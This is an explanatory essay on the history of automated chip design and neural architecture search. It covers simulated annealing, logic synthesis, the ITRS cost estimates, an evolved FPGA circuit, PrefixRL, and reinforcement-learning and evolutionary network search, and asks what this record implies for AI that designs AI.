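# Automated design of chips and neural networks before large language models, and what it implies for AI that designs AI

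## How a program searches for a design

Automated design is the use of computer programs to make design decisions that engineers would otherwise make by hand. Two of its products, computer chips and the neural networks that run on them, matter to the development of artificial intelligence. Programs have produced parts of commercial chip designs since the 1980s. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces programs that design neural networks back to at least the late 1980s. Much of this software works by search. It generates candidate designs one after another, scores each, and returns the best one it found.

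### Neural networks and the cost of training them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Input passes through a series of layers, each of which performs an operation on the output of the layer before it. The last layer gives the answer, such as the label "truck" for a photograph. The network's architecture, which a designer settles before training, consists of the number of layers, the operation and size of each, and the connections between them. In networks for images, the usual operations include convolution, which slides a small filter across the picture to pick out a local pattern, and pooling, which shrinks the picture by merging neighbouring values. The simplest architecture is a plain chain of layers. More elaborate ones branch, or let a layer's output skip over the layers that come next.

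Training sets the values of the weights. The training program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and researchers measure the computing time in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one GPU working for one day. Small networks train quickly on small pictures. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that training one network from a standard research collection takes about 0.7 GPU-hours on the CIFAR-10 pictures and 4 GPU-hours on a reduced version of ImageNet.

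Most of the early results use two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is much larger and harder. Its main set has more than 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes the yearly contest built on it, which began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions in its first five years. The usual score on both benchmarks is the test error, the share of unseen pictures that the network labels wrongly. A search also needs a separate validation set for comparing candidates. If it used the test pictures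 for several thousand comparisons, the winner's score would partly reflect luck with those pictures.

A low test error may reflect well-tuned training settings rather than a good architecture. Krizhevsky's page lists an early network with an 18% error on CIFAR-10. Jasper Snoek kept that architecture, used a program to tune training settings such as the penalty on large weights, and got 15%. Before crediting a new architecture with a three-point gain, researchers have to rule out better training settings as the cause.

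### Why nobody can try everything

A small network might be a chain of ten layers with five options for each layer, such as two sizes of convolution, two kinds of pooling, and a layer that passes its input through unchanged. There are 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible networks. If each takes an hour to train on one graphics processor, training them all would take about 1,115 years. An eleventh layer would raise that to more than 5,500 years. Adding processors shortens the time only in proportion to their number, so 800 would still need about 17 months to train all the ten-layer networks.

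To build one benchmark, researchers trained every network in a small search space three times on each of three image datasets. The space, described in *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), has six choices with five options each, which gives 15,625 networks. Only 6,466 of them are distinct, because some combinations are equivalent. At 0.7 GPU-hours each, training all 15,625 once on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 456 GPU-days, which is feasible for a well-equipped laboratory. The spaces that researchers actually want designs from are far too large to train in full. White and colleagues put one popular space at 10^18 networks and another at 10^35.

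### Search space, search strategy, evaluator

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) divides every search method into three parts. The paper covers neural architecture search (NAS), the automated choice of a network's layers, operations and connections, but the division fits chip design equally well.

The search space is the set of designs that the program may consider. In the example above, it is the 9,765,625 chains. It contains no network with twelve layers or a sixth operation, so no search of it can return one. People usually define the search space, basing it on designs that already work. According to White and colleagues, a small space full of hand-picked decisions makes a good design easy to find, while a large space of primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves room for something new. Elsken and colleagues conclude that a large improvement is unlikely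 in image classification, where the hand-made designs were already strong, because a space modelled on those designs can hardly yield a network that differs fundamentally from them.

The search strategy is the rule by which the program picks the next design to try. Random search samples designs from the space without using earlier results and keeps the best. It serves as a baseline, since a more elaborate strategy is worth using only if it finds a better design than random search does in the same space with the same budget. Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs and picks a good one as a parent. It makes a small change to a copy of the parent, such as adding a layer, then trains and scores the new design and adds it to the population, often discarding the worst or oldest member to make room.

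Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program that makes decisions. In architecture search, that program is often itself a neural network, which writes out a design one choice at a time. The reward is the finished design's score, and a training rule (in many cases a policy gradient) makes the choices behind high-scoring designs more likely next time. Because the reward comes only after the last choice and doesn't show which choices improved the score, the method has to estimate their effects statistically over many designs.

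In chip design, the older strategies include simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a design and, early in the search, accepts some that make it worse. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation*, object that such methods start from scratch on every problem and cannot use designs they have already explored. The main argument for a learned strategy is that it might carry its experience from one chip to the next, though this has to be tested experimentally.

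The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate: a training run, a simulator, a formula, or a design tool. White and colleagues write the whole task as one problem nested inside another. For a search space A, the program looks for

the architecture a in A that minimises L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) is the set of weights w that minimises L_train(w, a).

L_train is the error on the training pictures, and L_val is the error on the validation pictures. The inner problem is to train one network, and the outer problem is to choose among networks. Each step of the outer problem requires solving the inner one, which takes most of the computation. According to Elsken and colleagues, searches that train every candidate from scratch take on the order of thousands of GPU-days. White and colleagues point out an exception to the three-part division. Some methods train one set of weights shared by all candidates,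 and in these methods choosing and scoring are a single process.

Because evaluation takes so much computing time, most searches use a proxy, a quicker measure that stands in for the quantity that matters. For networks, the proxy may be the error after a short training run, after training on part of the data or on lower-resolution images, or for a smaller version of the network. Proxy scores are worse than the real ones, but this does no harm as long as they rank the candidates in the same order, because the search only compares candidates with each other. But Elsken and colleagues cite experiments in which the ranking changed dramatically when the proxy differed too much from the full evaluation. The search will then find the design with the best proxy score, which may not be the best design, even though its records show steady progress.

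### From specification to silicon

A chip is a piece of silicon that can carry billions of tiny switches, called transistors, joined by metal wires. Engineers design and check chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, follows a design through the whole process.

Chip design begins with a specification of the chip's purpose and its targets for power, performance and area (PPA), the three measures engineers use to judge the result. Engineers then choose the architecture, which for a chip means its division into large blocks, the sizes of its memories and the width of the connections between them. Next, they write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do in each clock cycle. For example, a line of RTL might set register C to the sum of registers A and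 B every cycle. Writing and checking this code takes most of the engineering hours.

Logic synthesis turns the RTL into gates, small circuits that compute simple logical functions such as AND and OR. The synthesis tool picks gates from a catalogue supplied by the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip, and tries thousands of alternatives to balance speed, area and power. It produces a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them but not their positions. Floorplanning sets the chip's outline and the positions of its large blocks, such as memories; choosing those positions is called macro placement. Placement then positions millions of small cells, and routing draws the wires that connect them, through ten metal layers in a cheap mobile chip and up to nineteen in a large AI processor.

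Positions matter because a signal has to arrive before the next tick of the clock. If the slowest path on the chip takes 0.2 nanoseconds, the clock cannot run faster than 5 gigahertz. On advanced manufacturing processes, the wires cause more of this delay than the gates do. A circuit with correct logic can therefore miss its speed target because of a poor layout, and the engineers then have to change it.

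Verification generally follows every design stage, as Huang and colleagues note, although lists of the stages often put it near the end. Engineers simulate the RTL on millions of generated inputs, prove mathematically that the netlist computes the same functions as the RTL, and check the finished layout for timing, power and the foundry's manufacturing rules. Wong and colleagues say verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort, depending on the design.

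The next step is tape-out, which IEEE's *IC design* defines as delivering the completed geometric database to the factory. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils for the chip's layers, and fabrication takes three to four months. According to Wong and colleagues, one advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars.

Those costs make chip design a different search problem from network design. A program that searches for networks can fully train its candidates and measure their performance directly, though this is expensive. A program that searches for chip designs can't manufacture ten thousand chips to see which is fastest, so it has to rely on estimates. The early estimates are rough. A placement tool, for example, typically tries to shorten the total length of wire and avoid crowding before any wire exists. Even running the ordinary design tools is slow. Huang and colleagues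 report that for programmable chips, where a new design doesn't have to be manufactured, going from source code to a finished configuration takes hours, which is too long to try all the options.

### Four kinds of automated designer

Talk of machines that design machines runs together four arrangements.

A conventional program can design part of a chip. Design Compiler, which the EDA software maker Synopsys introduced in 1987, followed procedures that programmers had written. Wong and colleagues call it the first commercial logic synthesis tool.

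A conventional program can also design a neural network. In the earliest case that Elsken and colleagues know of, from 1989, Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, to propose architectures. They trained the weights by the usual method.

A trained network can design part of a chip. The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which uses reinforcement learning for floorplanning. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* stresses that AlphaChip places blocks and does not invent the chip's architecture.

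A trained network can also design another network. In work published in 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used a recurrent network (one that produces a sequence step by step) to write out architectures as strings. Elsken and colleagues report that the search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, or about 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days.

A layout program may run faster on the faster chip it helped to produce, but its procedures remain as programmers wrote them. When a trained network does the designing, progress in networks could in principle produce a better designer, which could then design better networks. This would be a feedback loop, in which a better design speeds up or improves the making of the next one. Zoph and Le's system did not create such a loop, because the networks it designed were for classifying pictures and modelling text, and none of them could have taken over the designing.

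The record of such programs before language models (networks trained on text that can also write code) runs to about 2022. The break is clear in chip design software. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* dates Synopsys's reinforcement-learning tool to 2020, its generative AI to 2023 and its AI agents to 2025 and 2026. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a chip for running its future models and said that its existing models had sped up parts of the design (OpenAI, 2026). The older record is longer, and outsiders have had more time to test its claims. What can we learn from it about AI that designs its own hardware and successors?

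## Four decades of software that designs chips

Computer makers were among the first to use computers for design on a large scale. IBM began in the late 1950s with programs that produced the documentation for its 700-series machines, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*. By 1966, James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were drawing circuit modules on graphical displays, using software that checked the drawings for errors and converted them into mask patterns. These programs recorded and checked decisions that engineers had already made. By about 1980, chip companies were also automating some of these decisions, using mainframe tools that included automatic placement and wiring, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advanced CAD tools and the shift to the EWS*.

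Sanborn (1982) describes the company-wide Engineering Design System, first planned in the late 1960s, that IBM used to develop its 3081 mainframe of the early 1980s. Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000) report in *EDA in IBM*, a history by the company's own staff, that simulation exposed 84% of the 3081's logic errors before any hardware existed. Existing computers were thus doing part of the design work for new ones. Engineers sometimes had to wait for computer time, however. In Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*, the industry veteran Wally Rhines recalls that engineers sharing an IBM mainframe got nothing done in the last two weeks of a quarter, because the finance staff were using it to close the books.

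### Simulated annealing

One ceramic module in the 3081 carried 98 chips on a grid of 100 sites. There are about 4.7 × 10^157 ways to arrange them. An obvious method is to start from any arrangement, swap two chips, keep the swap if it shortens the wiring, and repeat. This usually ends in a local optimum, an arrangement that no single swap improves even though much better ones exist.

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, borrowed a remedy from physics. A melt that cools slowly can form a crystal with few defects, while fast cooling freezes the atoms in a disordered state. A program that accepts only improvements resembles the fast cooling. Theirs imitates the slow cooling:

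1. Start with any design and a high "temperature" T, which is only a control number in the same units as the cost.
2. Make a small random change and compute how much the cost changes.
3. If the cost falls or stays the same, keep the change. If it rises, keep the change with probability exp(−change in cost / T).
4. After many such attempts, lower T and repeat. Stop when the program accepts hardly any more changes.

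If a swap raises the cost by 2, the program accepts it with probability exp(−2/4), or 61%, at temperature 4, and exp(−2/0.5), or about 2%, at temperature 0.5. The program can therefore escape a local optimum at high temperatures, but does little except improve the details once the temperature is low. Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed that the broad features of a design settle at high temperatures and the fine ones at low temperatures.

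They tried the method on an IBM microprocessor design of about 5,000 gates, which the program had to divide between two chips. Signals that cross from one chip to the other are slow and need a pin on each, so the program minimized the number of pins plus a small penalty for an uneven split. The temperature started at 10 and fell by 10 percent at each stage. A random split needed about 3,000 pins per chip. Accepting only improvements reduced that to about 700, and annealing reduced it to 353 on one chip and 321 on the other.

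For the 98-chip module, an IBM 3033 mainframe tried 250,000 swaps in 12 minutes and found an arrangement with about 10% less estimated wire than the human designers' layout and congestion peaks about 30% lower. But the two layouts did not serve quite the same goal. The designers' layout was crowded in the middle, and the authors thought this was most likely because the chips with the tightest timing had been put there, close to as many others as possible. The program's cost function counted wire and congestion but not timing. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing: Quantitative Studies*, a sequel, says that a placement objective should also include penalties for factors such as timing and heat.

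Annealing had a smaller advantage in wiring the same module. Every method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried cut the peak wire density by more than 45% from a random routing, and the best annealing run cut it by 57%. They argued from the physics of disordered magnets that such problems have many nearly optimal solutions, none much better than the rest, so searching for the single best one has little benefit. Engineers widely adopted annealing. Swartz reports in *Placement Using Simulated Annealing* that it was used successfully for dividing circuits among chips, placement and routing.

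### What engineers stopped doing by hand

Annealing changes one thing at a time, which becomes slow when a chip has millions of cells. Analytic placement computes all the positions together. It treats the coordinates as continuous numbers, writes the total wire length as a smooth function of them, and finds the minimum with calculus. Suppose two cells sit in a row between fixed pins at positions 0 and 9, with a wire from the left pin to cell 1, from cell 1 to cell 2, and from cell 2 to the right pin. If the cost is the sum of the squared lengths, the program minimises

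x₁² + (x₂ − x₁)² + (9 − x₂)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives two linear equations, whose solution is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 6. A real chip gives the same kind of system with millions of unknowns, but a computer can solve it quickly because most cells connect to only a few others. The cells usually overlap in this solution, so the program adds forces that push them out of crowded regions, solves again, and repeats until it can move every cell to a legal position nearby. Squared length is a proxy for the delay and power that engineers care about. Engineers no longer decide where individual cells go, but they still set the chip's outline and timing targets. For a long time they also placed most of the large memory blocks, a job that Google later gave to AlphaChip.

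Logic synthesis automated an earlier step in chip design, choosing the gates. Before it, engineers drew the gates and their connections by hand. IBM's early synthesis programs handled only a restricted circuit style and took exponentially longer as circuits grew. In 1979 the company began its Logic Synthesis System with a more modest goal, which was to meet the same requirements for speed, area and testability as the engineers' own logic. Darringer and colleagues explain that the output did not have to be optimal because the engineers' logic wasn't optimal either.

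The program did this through many small rewritings. The patent *Logic Synthesizer* (Darringer and Joyner, 1987) lists the stages. The program turns the description into AND and OR gates, simplifies them, converts the result to NAND or NOR gates (an AND or OR with its output inverted), simplifies again, and replaces these with gates the factory can make. A typical simplification in ordinary logic replaces "(A and B) or (A and C)", which takes three gates, with "A and (B or C)", which takes two. Each rewriting affects only a small group of neighbouring gates, so the running time stays manageable.

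IBM put the system into production in 1982. *LSS* (Darringer, 1984) reports that the system produced 90% of more than a hundred chip parts in one project, and attributes the success partly to the engineers, who worked closely with the programmers so that the system would incorporate their way of designing. But a trivial change to the input could produce a completely different circuit, which undid any hand-tuning done later in the design process. IBM later wrote software that protected the unchanged parts. When wires began to account for more of the delay than gates did, the company also had to merge synthesis with placement, because a program could no longer identify the fast circuits without accounting for positions.

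Another IBM program, in production from 1982, could prove that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. For large designs such as the 3081, this removed the need to test the function again at the gate level. Such proofs are a large part of why engineers could trust automatically generated logic. A synthesis program may produce a slow or wasteful circuit, but an independent check can establish whether the circuit computes the intended function.

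### The industry's estimate of the savings

The best-known figures for the savings from design automation come from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), a planning document the chip industry compiled jointly. Its design chapter, *2001 Design* (2001), put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser at about $15 million, against $342 million if design technology had not advanced since 1993. Two years later *デザイン* (2003), the Japanese version of the chapter, gave about $20 million and $630 million. By the 2011 edition of the ITRS, the reference chip was a larger one for consumer portable devices, and the figures were $25.7 million and $7,708 million.

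Nobody observed the larger numbers. ITRS computed them from a simple formula:

labour cost = cost of an engineer per year × gates in the chip ÷ gates one engineer can design per year.

The cost of software licences is calculated the same way, using the price of one engineer's tools instead of the salary. The 2011 chip has 48.9 million logic gates. At that year's estimated productivity of 1.2 million gates per designer per year, it takes about 41 designer-years. At the 1990 figure of 4,000 gates, it would take about 12,200. The ratio of the two productivities is 300, so the counterfactual cost is 300 times the actual cost.

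So everything depends on that ratio. The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated it for ITRS, one change in practice at a time:

| Year | Change in practice | Gates per designer per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block all the way from RTL to layout | 9,090 |
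| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling above the RTL level | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on one chip | 1,200,000 |

Most of the 300-fold increase in productivity comes from reusing old blocks and repeating identical cores, which together account for a factor of about 37, rather than from design software. The remaining factor of about 8 includes a 1995 staffing change. Without that change, new tools and modelling methods account for roughly a factor of 5. The estimate also omits whatever the tools of the 1980s had saved, because it compares 2011 with 1990, when engineers already had automatic layout and logic synthesis.

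The figure is unreliable even as an estimate of all the changes together. The formula assumes that twice as many gates take twice as much work, and it counts a copied core as new design work. A Japanese working group estimated 1999 productivity at 360,000 gates per designer for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, roughly 6 and 12 times the Gartner/Dataquest figure. More fundamentally, no company would have spent $7.7 billion designing a chip for a portable device. It would have made a simpler chip, as ITRS partly acknowledges when it warns that without better tools "designs will be forced to have less valuable content". The loss would have been the value of the features left out, which the formula does not measure.

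ITRS also had an interest in the cost comparison, which supports the complaint in its design chapter that companies invest far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints at an industry conference that the roadmap's famous cost chart was based on one design from one company. This is hearsay from a firm that sells its own market research, but Semico gives a plausible reason for the lack of better data: a competitor who knew a company's design costs could work out how far that company could cut its prices.

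The ITRS figures more strongly suggest that higher productivity did not make chip design cheap. According to the ITRS, productivity has to more than double with each generation of manufacturing technology just to keep design costs from growing exponentially. Engineers used the savings from the tools to design larger chips, and the research effort behind Moore's law also kept rising.

### A circuit evolved on one chip

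Industrial tools follow strict conventions. Gates output a 0 or a 1, a clock synchronizes the circuit, and signals must arrive on time even if the factory makes slower transistors than usual. IBM's timing program for the 3081 computed delays for nearly the slowest and nearly the fastest chips the process could yield, so that every working chip would be usable. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, tried a search without such conventions.

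In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that can be rewired by loading new settings. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, and it had no clock. These limits made the task hard, because a cell reacts within a few nanoseconds and the tones repeat about a hundred thousand times more slowly, and many people told Thompson it could not work.

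A string of 1,800 bits described each design. An evolutionary program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The program carried the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating good ones. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best one separated the tones without visible error.

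Thompson then froze cells one by one to see which mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one of them severely damaged performance. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers normally try to suppress both effects.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, though another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations,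 the search had recovered perfect performance. He expected the circuit to fail on another chip of the same type, but this paper reports no such test.

The search had worked correctly. The program tested designs on one piece of silicon in one room and found one that scored well there, but the score did not include robustness. Thompson had met the same problem earlier in the work, when circuits that passed the input straight to the output got a small positive score from quirks of the measurement, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted two constants in the scoring formula until those circuits scored zero. An earlier scoring rule, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

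A second group, from Bell Labs, got a similar result in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) when it evolved FPGA circuits to oscillate at a chosen frequency. The circuits met the goal by aliasing a harmonic of the target frequency, and their frequency varied with temperature and from chip to chip.

Thompson proposed a better evaluator, which would test each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score it on whether it worked on all of them. Testing would then provide the reliability that conventional design gets by following rules. It is unclear whether this approach could have competed commercially. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, looking back after 25 years, found no mainstream application for evolved hardware. The tools that chip companies did adopt kept the digital conventions and searched for designs within them.

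### Learned tools before language models

By 2020 some of these tools used reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's PrefixRL, which Rajarshi Roy, Jonathan Raiman and colleagues presented in 2021, designs adders, the circuits that add binary numbers. The difficulty in addition is that a carry from the lowest bit may travel all the way to the highest, so the circuit has to work out whether each block of neighbouring bits produces a carry or passes one along. A 64-bit adder may merge neighbouring blocks one after another in 63 steps, which takes few gates but is slow, or in a tree of six levels, which is fast but takes more gates and wires. An enormous number of designs fall between these extremes.

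PrefixRL represents the state of a design as a grid in which each entry records whether the circuit contains the node for a given block of bits. An action adds or removes one node, after which the software repairs the grid so that it still describes a correct adder. A synthesis tool then turns the design into gates and measures its area and delay. The reward is the reduction in a weighted sum of area and delay. A neural network learns from many such steps to predict how much each possible action will eventually improve the design. Changing the weights in the sum determines whether the method favors smaller adders or faster ones.

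Roy and colleagues report 64-bit adders up to 30.2% smaller than existing designs with the same delay, and 32-bit adders up to 16.0% smaller. In 2022 NVIDIA reported that its 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one produced by a leading commercial tool, and that its Hopper GPU contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI. These are all the developer's own figures. The 13,000 figure counts copies rather than distinct designs, and making an adder a quarter smaller reduces the area of the whole GPU by far less than a quarter. NVIDIA says that training for the 64-bit case took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 ordinary processors running synthesis for each GPU. That much computation is worthwhile only because a company uses the same small circuit thousands of times.

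Unlike the search that produced Thompson's circuit, PrefixRL searches only among designs that add correctly, so it cannot save area by getting sums wrong. Roy and colleagues also trained it using open-source synthesis software and an open-source catalogue of gates, then moved the resulting adders to an industrial catalogue, where they still beat those from a commercial tool. At least some of the gain therefore did not depend on the evaluator that guided the search.

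Synopsys's DSO.ai, from 2020, and Cadence's Cerebrus, from 2021, search over the settings of existing synthesis and layout tools, which still design the circuits. These tools have a great many settings that interact, such as how hard to optimize for speed at each stage and how densely to pack the cells. Engineers used to try combinations by hand, learning from each run, and a run on a large block can take many hours. DSO.ai and Cerebrus launch many runs in parallel, score them on power, performance and area, and use the results to choose the next settings. They can also apply what they have learned to a later version of the same chip.

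The published results for Cadence's Cerebrus and Synopsys's DSO.ai come from the vendors. At launch, Cadence advertised up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area for Cerebrus. In early 2023, Synopsys announced that customers had taken 100 commercial designs to tape-out with DSO.ai, with productivity gains of more than three times and up to 25% lower power in some projects. The "up to" figures are best cases, and the vendors choose which cases to publish. The number of tape-outs is better evidence that DSO.ai is useful, since a chip company does not risk the price of a mask set on a tool it distrusts, but it doesn't show that the learning algorithm is the reason. A tuner that runs hundreds of configurations may beat an engineer who has time for twenty because it tries more of them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to try the same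 number of random configurations on the same design.

Chip companies have little reason to compare new design tools with old ones on the same chip. A company will not pay to design a chip again with the old tools just for comparison, and comparing it with the company's next chip would not isolate the effect of the software, because the two will also differ in size, manufacturing process and reused blocks. Forty years of industrial use are good evidence that automated design works and saves a great deal of labour, since no engineering team could place millions of cells by hand, but we can learn little from them about how much any particular search strategy contributes. Researchers who search for neural networks are better placed to find out, because a random-search baseline needs only computing time.

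## Neural architecture search: the methods and their developers' results

Programs evolved neural networks long before 2016. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), the best-known of these methods. It starts with minimal networks whose inputs connect straight to their outputs, and mutations add connections and units. NEAT numbers every addition so that it can line up matching parts when it combines two parents. It also makes each network compete mainly with others of similar structure, which gives new structures time to improve. NEAT also evolves the weights, which works for small networks but is hard to scale to image classifiers with millions of weights. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues point out that NEAT finishes one generation before starting the next,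 so when each network trains on its own machine, the fast machines sit idle until the slow ones finish. They add that evolved image classifiers had remained less accurate than hand-designed ones until their own work.

### A network that writes networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a recurrent network, which they called the "controller", to generate architectures. For each convolutional layer, the controller chooses a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. At each step it computes a probability for each option, draws one according to those probabilities, and uses it as input to the next step. For each earlier layer, it also computes the probability of a direct connection to the new layer. The filter choices alone give 64 options per layer, or about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks.

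The system trains each network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 50 epochs (passes through the data), then measures its accuracy R on the other 5,000 training pictures. The aim is to find controller weights θ that make the expected value of R as high as possible. Calculus can't give the effect of θ on R directly, because R comes out of a whole training run on a design made of discrete choices. The REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, instead estimates from samples the direction in which to change θ:

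(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in network k, Rₖ is that network's accuracy, and b is a baseline, a moving average of earlier accuracies. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes a choice more likely, and (Rₖ − b) sets the sign and size of the step. If b is 0.90, the update makes all the choices in a network with an accuracy of 0.93 more likely, with a factor of 0.03, and those in a network with an accuracy of 0.88 less likely, with a factor of −0.02. Without the baseline, both factors would be positive and close to 0.9, and the program would need many more samples to detect the small difference between them. In practice, Zoph and Le used the cube of the accuracy as the reward, which widens the gap between 0.90 and 0.93 from 0.03 to about 0.075.

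The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. It began with six-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 networks. Zoph and Le took the network with the best validation accuracy, tuned its training settings, trained it fully and measured its test error.

The first search produced a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50%. Letting the controller also choose strides (how far a filter moves between positions) made the search harder, and the error was 6.01%. For the third search, Zoph and Le fixed the positions of two pooling layers and had the controller choose only 13 layers, each standing for a block of three. The resulting 39-layer network had an error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which raised the number of weights from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%.

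In their abstract, Zoph and Le compare this 3.65% with 3.74% for a DenseNet, a hand-designed network with dense connections between its layers. But a newer version, DenseNet-BC, had already reached 3.46% with only 25.6 million weights. Zoph and Le list it in their results but call the comparison inexact, because DenseNet-BC reduces its number of weights with 1-by-1 convolutions, which they had not used. Their program came close to the best human design but did not beat it, and the last 0.82 points of its improvement came from enlarging the network by hand.

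The same method also designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every word of a text. Researchers score such networks by perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, a network using this cell scored 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier network. It had more than twice as many weights as the earlier network, but a version of about the earlier network's size still scored 64.0.

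### Designing one cell and stacking it

The main obstacle to searching on ImageNet was the time each training run took. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) avoided this by searching for only a small part of the network. Successful hand-designed networks repeat the same block many times, so the researchers had a controller design such blocks, called cells, on CIFAR-10. They then stacked copies of the cells into a larger network for ImageNet, called NASNet. It has normal cells, which preserve the height and width of their input, and reduction cells, which halve them.

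Each cell consists of five blocks, and the controller makes five choices per block. It picks two inputs, each of which may be the output of one of the two previous cells or of an earlier block. For each input, it picks one of 13 operations, such as a 3-by-3 convolution or 5-by-5 pooling. It then picks whether to combine the results by adding them or by placing them side by side. The pair of cells therefore takes 50 choices, whatever the depth of the final network.

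The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each, using about 500 GPUs over four days. It used proximal policy optimization instead of REINFORCE, which the researchers found slower and less stable. They then trained the 250 best designs to convergence and chose the best one, NASNet-A. They reused the structure of its cells for ImageNet and trained new weights.

People still decided many parts of the design. They fixed the overall chain of cells, where the reduction cells went, the number of repeats and the number of filters, which they doubled wherever the image shrank. They chose the 13 operations because these were common in the literature. They set the order of the steps inside each convolution, and applied every separable convolution (a variety that needs less computation) twice because trials had shown that this helped. They also ran preliminary experiments to find a search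 space whose networks trained well. During final training they used a new technique, ScheduledDropPath, which randomly switches off paths through the cell, increasingly often as training goes on.

On ImageNet, NASNet-A classified 82.7% of the test pictures correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published hand design. SENet, a hand design that was still unpublished, also reached 82.7%, but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per picture against NASNet's 23.8 billion. These results are better evidence for the cell than its CIFAR-10 score, because the search never used ImageNet and so could not have fitted the cell to it. The search space did draw on ImageNet experience, though, since its repeated blocks follow Inception and ResNet, which people had developed for that benchmark.

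### Evolution with a limited lifespan

Real and colleagues searched the same space with a simpler strategy, which they call aging evolution or regularized evolution:

1. Train 100 random architectures. These are the first population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random. The most accurate of the 25 becomes the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change to the copy.
4. Train the copy, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
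5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is, and go back to step 2.

After 20,000 networks, the program returns the most accurate one it has trained. Step 3 either connects one operation to a different input or replaces the operation with another from the list, but it leaves the copy unchanged 5% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes the search favour its best networks more strongly. With 25 draws from 100, allowing repeats, the most accurate network in the population is among the candidates only about 22% of the time, so others often become parents. With a single draw, the method would be a kind of random search.

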